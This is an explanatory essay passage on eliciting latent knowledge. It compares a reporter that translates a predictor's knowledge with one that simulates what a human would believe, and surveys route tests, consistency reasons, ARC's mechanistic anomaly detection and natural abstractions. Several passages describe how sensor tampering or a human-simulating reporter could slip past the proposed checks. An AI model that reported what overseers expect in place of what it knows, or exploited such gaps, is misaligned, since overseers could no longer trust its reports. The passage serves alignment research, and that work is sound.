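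More recent work also looks for hidden knowledge in models like these. *MechELK* (2026) includes among its tests quirky models and 817 questions that tend to draw popular falsehoods from language models. The questions are a useful addition because a method that recovered popular belief would do badly on them. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second personality inside the model to report what the model knows. This personality has direct access to the model's states, so it doesn't need a separate decoder. But it is also a character, and if people can check its answers only when they already know the truth, it could learn to say what a well-informed person would believe.

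### People who pretend not to know

Human brains also seem to have separate states for other people's beliefs. *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans* (Jamali et al., 2021), which Zhu and colleagues cite, found that single neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, can carry information about what someone else believes. Like the attention heads in Mistral, these neurons could belong to either kind of system, because both kinds have to represent the belief they infer.

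We can learn more about the process from people's mistakes. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026) asked 1,001 adults to play either Battleship, searching a grid for hidden ships, or Hangman, guessing a word letter by letter. Each person played five games normally and five in which they could see the solution throughout but had to play as if they couldn't.

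Players were very good at pretending not to know the answer. In Battleship, pretenders took about 16 guesses to find the ships, the same as in normal games. In Hangman, they made more wrong guesses on words that were harder to guess, and their wrong guesses made sense for someone who didn't know the answer. When other players watched recordings and tried to spot the pretenders, they were right 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

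A simple statistical classifier did better, scoring 72 per cent in Battleship and 60 per cent in Hangman, because the pretenders overacted. Battleship players are normally about 0.1 seconds faster when a guess hits a ship than when it misses, but pretenders were 0.3 seconds faster. Their games were also too typical, with fewer very lucky or very unlucky ones. Mazor and colleagues conclude that people run a simplified "cartoon" of their own minds. This falls somewhere between the two theories, since people do run a simulation, but they simulate a model of their thinking instead of the thinking itself. The researchers can't rule out that some players managed to ignore the solution and play normally, but that wouldn't explain why pretend games were so alike.

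If a reporter's model of the guard is also oversimplified, it will share less structure with the world than an accurate model of the guard would. A low resemblance score might then come from a crude simulator, and a better simulator would score higher without being any closer to a direct reporter.

Another complication is that, in one of the Hangman tests, knowing the word affected players' idea of what someone who didn't know it would do. Players had to continue from "_A_A_A", knowing that the word was a fruit. In normal play, 90 per cent guessed B or N next, presumably with BANANA in mind. Among players who knew the word was BANANA but pretended not to, 78 per cent did. Among those who knew it was PAPAYA but pretended not to, only 29 per cent did, although a player who really didn't know the word would have had the same evidence in both cases.

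A human simulator that shares states with the predictor could make the same mistake. After a hidden theft, it might report that the guard is 95 per cent sure the diamond is safe, when the guard is actually 99.9 per cent sure. Its answer would then depend on the theft, which the guard can't see, even though it was still estimating the guard's opinion.

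## What could be added to resemblance to tell the two apart?

We can tell the two apart by testing how information reaches an answer, without asking how closely anyone's model resembles the world. A pure human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, so if we hold those fixed, changes elsewhere in the predictor can't affect its states, though they can still affect a direct translator's. For example, a simulator whose estimate of the guard's opinion shifts after a hidden theft is using information the guard doesn't have, so it isn't a pure human simulator.

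### Holding the video fixed

The test needs several predictor states that go with the same video and actions but differ in what really happened. Christiano and colleagues write out a version of their problem as code in which the reporter reads one complete state, drawn at random from those that the predictor thinks fit the evidence. We can use the same procedure to draw many states for one case:

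1. Record the actions and the whole video.
2. Draw predictor states that fit both.
3. Ask the reporter the same question about each state.
4. Check whether its answers, or the internal states behind them, vary.

In the strange-correlations example, when feature X is present and the diamond looks safe, it is actually safe in about 2 per cent of cases, according to the predictor. Out of 1,000 draws, a direct translator should report that the diamond is safe in about 20 and gone in about 980. A human simulator answers about 50 per cent on every draw.

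The test also detects some reporters that a comparison of structures would miss. A simulator that runs the predictor's own net on the guard's evidence shares every arrow with the predictor, but it also gives the same answer for all 1,000 draws. The same is true of a reporter that searches the human net more thoroughly than any person could, because it still starts from the video and the actions.

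However, variation alone doesn't show that a reporter is direct. A reporter that used the predictor's state as a source of random numbers would also vary its answers. It might answer "safe" for 500 of the draws, regardless of where the diamond was. To rule it out, we have to know which draws contain a theft, but the draws are expressed in the predictor's variables. We could stage hidden thefts and record what happened, but that would test only the kinds of tampering that people can devise.

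The test also can't tell a translator from a simulator when the video and actions determine the facts. In the transistor case, the predictor infers the theft from the action sequence. If every state that fits those actions includes the theft, a translator gives the same answer each time, just as a simulator does. We would then have to edit the predictor's state, changing the fact but not the video.

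That is hard if the network computes the two together. Suppose one neuron is at 0 for an open theft, 1 for a hidden theft and 2 for a safe diamond. The video shows a diamond at levels 1 and 2, so moving the neuron from 2 to 1 is the edit we want. But to make it we have to know what level 1 means, which is part of the translation we wanted from the reporter. If we move the neuron to 0 by mistake, the video changes too, so a simulator's answer also changes and we might take the simulator for a translator. Freezing the predictor's final output wouldn't prevent this, because a simulator could compute the video from the neuron.

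So if a reporter's answer stays the same across states that we know differ on some matter, the test shows that the reporter isn't direct about that matter. If the answer changes, we know only that the reporter isn't a pure simulator. A reporter whose estimate of the guard's opinion shifts slightly after a hidden theft would pass a test that looked for any change at all, so we still have to ask how much change is enough. We would also have to repeat the test on many cases, since a reporter that stops at whichever argument it finds first may be direct in one case and not in another.

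### Why do the answers fit together?

Both reporters give consistent answers. If either reports that the diamond is in the room after ten minutes, it will usually report that the diamond is still there after eleven, as people would expect. Christiano and colleagues suggest looking at why the answers are consistent. A good predictor must contain something that makes diamonds stay where they are, and the translator's answers are consistent because they expose it. The human simulator's answers are consistent largely because it searches for a consistent story about the video.

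A reason here is a way of checking that the answers will probably be consistent. The crudest way is to run the whole system on many inputs and check whether the answers are consistent. A better way might be to find that one neuron represents the diamond's presence at ten minutes, another represents its presence at eleven, and a strong connection runs from the first to the second.

We could try to find out why a model's two answers agree by cutting the connection in the predictor that would make a translator's answers agree. A translator's answers should then stop agreeing, while a simulator's should still agree as long as the predicted video looks normal, because its own copy of the human net includes the expectation that diamonds stay put.

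Christiano and colleagues consider three uses for reasons in training. The first is to prefer simple ones, since the simulator's consistency takes an extra step: the predictor has to explain the patterns in the video before the simulator can explain them again in human terms. The second is to prefer reasons that are facts about the predictor instead of the reporter. The third is the comparison of probabilities introduced earlier. Writing H for the hypothesis of a correct match between the two models, we accept H if

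P(reason | H) / P(reason | random reporter) > 1 / P(H).

For example, suppose H starts with a probability of one in a million, and we check relationships that would almost certainly hold if H were true but would hold half the time for a random reporter. If 20 independent relationships hold, the likelihood ratio is 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, which makes H slightly more likely than not. If 30 hold, the odds in favour of H are about 1,000 to 1.

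Suppose we look inside the reporter and find a procedure that tries settings of the human net until all 30 relationships hold. The relationships would then hold whether or not H was true, so the ratio falls to about 1 and the probability of H returns to one in a million. The search *explains away* the evidence, just as finding a fake picture in front of the camera would explain away the diamond on the guard's screen.

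This directly addresses the problem that a simulator may score high on resemblance because it copied its structure from the human model. It would also be difficult to game. Christiano and colleagues point out that if a bad reporter finds a clever way to be consistent, the explanation for its consistency will often lie in its reasoning about what the training process expects, not in the predictor.

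But a search isn't always a bad sign, because the predictor may itself search for a story that fits the first part of the video, and a translator would inherit its consistency from that search. This approach could also wrongly approve a simulator that runs the predictor's own net on the guard's evidence, since that simulator's answers fit together because of facts about the predictor, as a translator's do. The route test would catch this simulator, so the two tests are more useful together.

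The ratio varies by degree, but unlike a resemblance score it has a non-arbitrary cut-off. To use it, we would need a prior probability for H, a definition of a random reporter and a precise account of what counts as a reason. Christiano and colleagues didn't have an exact version of any of these, though they described the approach as probably their most exciting.

### The normal reason for a picture

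By the end of 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had shifted almost entirely to this approach, as its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains. The new version doesn't use a reporter. It starts with cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault, and tries to explain why the predictor forecasts such a specific pattern: millions of pixels that look like a diamond, from several angles, hardly changing over time. It then checks whether the diamond appears for the same reason in a new case.

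Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and built a lookalike, rather than because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms, as it normally would. The Alignment Research Center argues that even an atom-for-atom copy would count as abnormal. A diamond normally keeps its arrangement because small disturbances can't dislodge its atoms, but the swap was an enormous disturbance that someone engineered to leave the arrangement unchanged.

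The overlap between the human model and the world isn't a problem here, because nobody compares the predictor with a model of human beliefs or of the world. People provide only a set of cases without tampering and the observation that the diamond looks safe.

In practice there will be many reasons for a diamond to look safe, and a little tampering may slip into training. ARC proposes choosing a small number ε, larger than the share of training cases that tampering could account for. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the cases might be the complete set of good reasons. If some such set fails to explain a new case, the method treats that case as suspicious.

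Suppose that in 95 per cent of the training cases where the diamond looks safe, nobody tried to steal it. In 4.9 per cent the vault stopped a thief, and in 0.1 per cent someone tampered with the sensors. With ε at 1 per cent, every acceptable set must include the first two reasons, so a new case in which the vault stops a thief passes. A new case of tampering raises an alarm, because the first two reasons alone form an acceptable set and don't explain why the diamond looks safe in that case.

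The result changes if thieves are rarer in training. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in 99.4 per cent of cases, and the vault stopped a thief in only 0.5 per cent. The first reason, that nobody tried to steal it, is now an acceptable set by itself, so a successful defence raises the same alarm as tampering. ARC considers this a serious problem, because we want a capable AI to defend the diamond in ways that never came up in training.

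Its tentative answer is to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, the camera and the plate both look normal because the diamond is there. If a robber has tampered with both, their nearest shared cause is the robber. The method would look for an explanation that covers each sensor's reading in the new case but as little as possible of the agreement between them. After tampering, what the robber did to each sensor can explain its reading and leave the agreement unexplained, but after a real defence the agreement can't be left out, because the diamond's safety explains it along with both readings.

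A poor choice of sensors can lead the method to pick out what humans would believe instead of what happened. If we replaced the camera and the plate with reports from two guards who watch the same video, the nearest shared cause of the reports would be the video. The method would then pick out what the video shows and miss a hidden theft.

Once ε is fixed, this method gives a yes-or-no answer for each case. The cut-off depends on how much tampering developers think they have let into training, and they can at least investigate that amount.

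### Can anyone always tell two mechanisms apart?

All this assumes that if a picture can come about in two ways, something in the predictor shows which way it did. The Fermat test shows why this might fail. Primes pass it and so does 561, but for different reasons. A number n passes for every base a that shares no prime factor with it if n's prime factors are all different and, for each factor p, p − 1 divides n − 1. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The factors of 561 are 3, 11 and 17, and it meets the condition because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

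A better test, Rabin–Miller, tells the two apart by repeatedly halving the exponent. Dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ by 561 leaves 1, so 561 passes the Fermat test for a = 2. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 also leaves 1, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67. If 561 were prime, any number whose square leaves 1 would leave either 1 or 560. Since 67 is neither, 561 isn't prime.

But someone who has the Fermat test doesn't automatically have the better one. As Alignment Research Center notes, people knew the Fermat test for many years before they found a reliable alternative in the 1970s, and there is no obvious mechanical way to turn one into the other. A predictor might likewise have learned to forecast a normal picture in two kinds of situation without learning anything that separates them. In a sense, such a predictor wouldn't *know* that someone had tampered with the camera. Even perfect labels for hidden thefts might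 not help, because training might be unable to find a translator.

Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* separates two conjectures. The first is that we can efficiently find a way to tell good actions from tampering, and the second is that we can efficiently find explanations specific enough to do it. In 2022 ARC had no strong argument for either conjecture and no convincing counterexample to either. It knew of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms produced the same result and nobody had an efficient way to tell them apart. Even so, it gave only about a 20 per cent chance that some precise version of the first conjecture was both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

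In the same essay's simple example of what success might look like, researchers find a neuron for the model's belief that a person is in front of the camera. They check that turning it on makes a face appear in the predicted video, and that it is active when we would expect a person to be there. The first check would help rule out a neuron that represents what an observer *thinks*. In a predictor that works forwards in time, a guard's belief comes after the picture, so changing the belief shouldn't change the picture. But a neuron that meant "a person or a convincing photograph of one" would pass both checks unless the second included photographs.

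### How far the search for reasons has got

Experiments on anomaly detection have given mixed results. Mallen and colleagues' detector for Bob's questions was an early success. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested many more ways of using a model's internal states to spot cases that differ from the training environment. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

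The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has turned to the earlier step of finding explanations. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one researcher's view and not the whole organisation's, lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the 2026 plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and the researcher can't say how it would work. Another difficulty is that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its finished code reveals nothing beyond what it does. If a network's workings could be hidden in its weights in this way, we would have to watch the structure form during training to find the reasons for its answers.

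The clearest progress is on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a simple network with random weights without running any inputs through it. They describe the activity in each layer by its averages, its correlations and some finer corrections, then calculate how the next layer changes that description.

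They prove that for networks of fixed depth with n neurons per layer, the method can reach a given small error about n times faster than sampling, ignoring constant factors. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers, 256 neurons per layer and a more common activation function, the method sometimes did more than 100 times better than sampling.

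Its advantage also grew as the events became rarer, which would be useful for hidden thefts. But a random network has no concept of a diamond and no normal reason for showing one. To explain the SmartVault's predictor, ARC would have to do something similar for structure learned in training.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who came back to run ARC in 2026, describes its plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He still expects explanations to help developers train systems on the causes of what the sensors show, but ARC has done little on this recently because finding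 any explanation is probably the harder step.

### Concepts that the predictor and people might share

The search might be easier if the predictor already used human concepts. John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that some summaries of the world are so useful that many different kinds of mind will come to use them. If "diamond" is one of these, we should be able to find it in the predictor.

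A natural summary captures what many parts of the world have in common. Once we know it, learning about one part does little to help us predict the others. For instance, many frames of the SmartVault's video show the same diamond, so the diamond's shape, position and any small scratch on it help to predict all of them. Given that information, most frames are roughly independent.

This suggests a way to detect a switch. Suppose the predictor gives a 50 per cent chance that the diamond has a scratch. If the same diamond will be in view all day, seeing a scratch at noon raises the chance of seeing it at one o'clock to nearly 100 per cent. If someone is going to cover the camera with a stock photograph of a diamond between noon and one, the chance of seeing a scratch at one o'clock stays at 50 per cent. So we can tell from the predictor's own probabilities that the two pictures have different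 sources. But if a thief records the real diamond at noon and plays the recording back, the scratch will appear in both pictures and the test will miss the switch.

The guard's belief about the diamond may be a natural summary too. If the guard thinks the diamond is gone, they will write it in the log, phone the owner and call the police. The belief explains why these events go together, just as the diamond explains why the frames do. A predictor that forecasts what the guard will do could therefore contain both summaries, so finding a natural one doesn't tell us which we have found. We would have to check whether it summarises things the diamond affects, such as the pressure plate and the weight of the thief's bag, or things the belief affects, such as the log and the phone call.

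We can also work out when a variable in one model must be translatable into a variable in another. Suppose the predictor and a person agree about the probabilities of two observations, and that the observations are independent once we know some variable P in the predictor. Suppose also that the person has a variable Q that we can read off either observation alone. If we fix P, the two readings of Q are independent, yet they always match. This is possible only if neither reading varies, so P must determine Q.

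This guarantee is more useful for the guard's belief than for the diamond. We can read the belief from the log alone or from the phone call alone, but we can read the diamond's presence from the camera alone only if nobody tampers with the camera. The guarantee therefore fails when someone does tamper with it, and those are the cases that matter. The predictor may also have no variable for the diamond once a screen covers the camera. An efficient predictor of the video might calculate only what the screen will show, not what happens behind it.

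*Abstractions are not Natural* questions whether different minds would share concepts at all. In its example, agents can turn each pixel in a six-by-six grid black or white. One agent scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Another scores for black pixels in the central four-by-four square and white ones round the rim. If both have limited memory, the first will find it useful to think in halves and the second to think of a centre and a rim, even though they see the same grid. An agent with plenty of memory could store a separate rule for every pixel and use neither concept. The essay concludes that minds share concepts only if they have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals.

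A defender of the hypothesis replies in the comments that similar surroundings are necessary but similar goals and limits are not, as long as the goals require fairly general abilities and the system acquires them. Narrower agents would use different selections from the same set of concepts. Sensory differences matter less as ability grows. For example, people can't see infrared or radio waves but still came to find both concepts useful. On this view, the two agents in the grid are too specialised to be a counterexample.

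The SmartVault's predictor falls somewhere between these cases. It needs general ability to forecast complicated events, but its only goal is to get the video right. Its concepts should therefore partly overlap with ours, and the hypothesis doesn't give a yes-or-no test of whether a particular answer is direct. The more closely the predictor's concepts match ours, the shorter the translator's dictionary can be, so complexity penalties are more likely to favour the translator. But the guard's model and any copy of it would use those same concepts, so a resemblance score would be even less able to distinguish the translator from the simulator.
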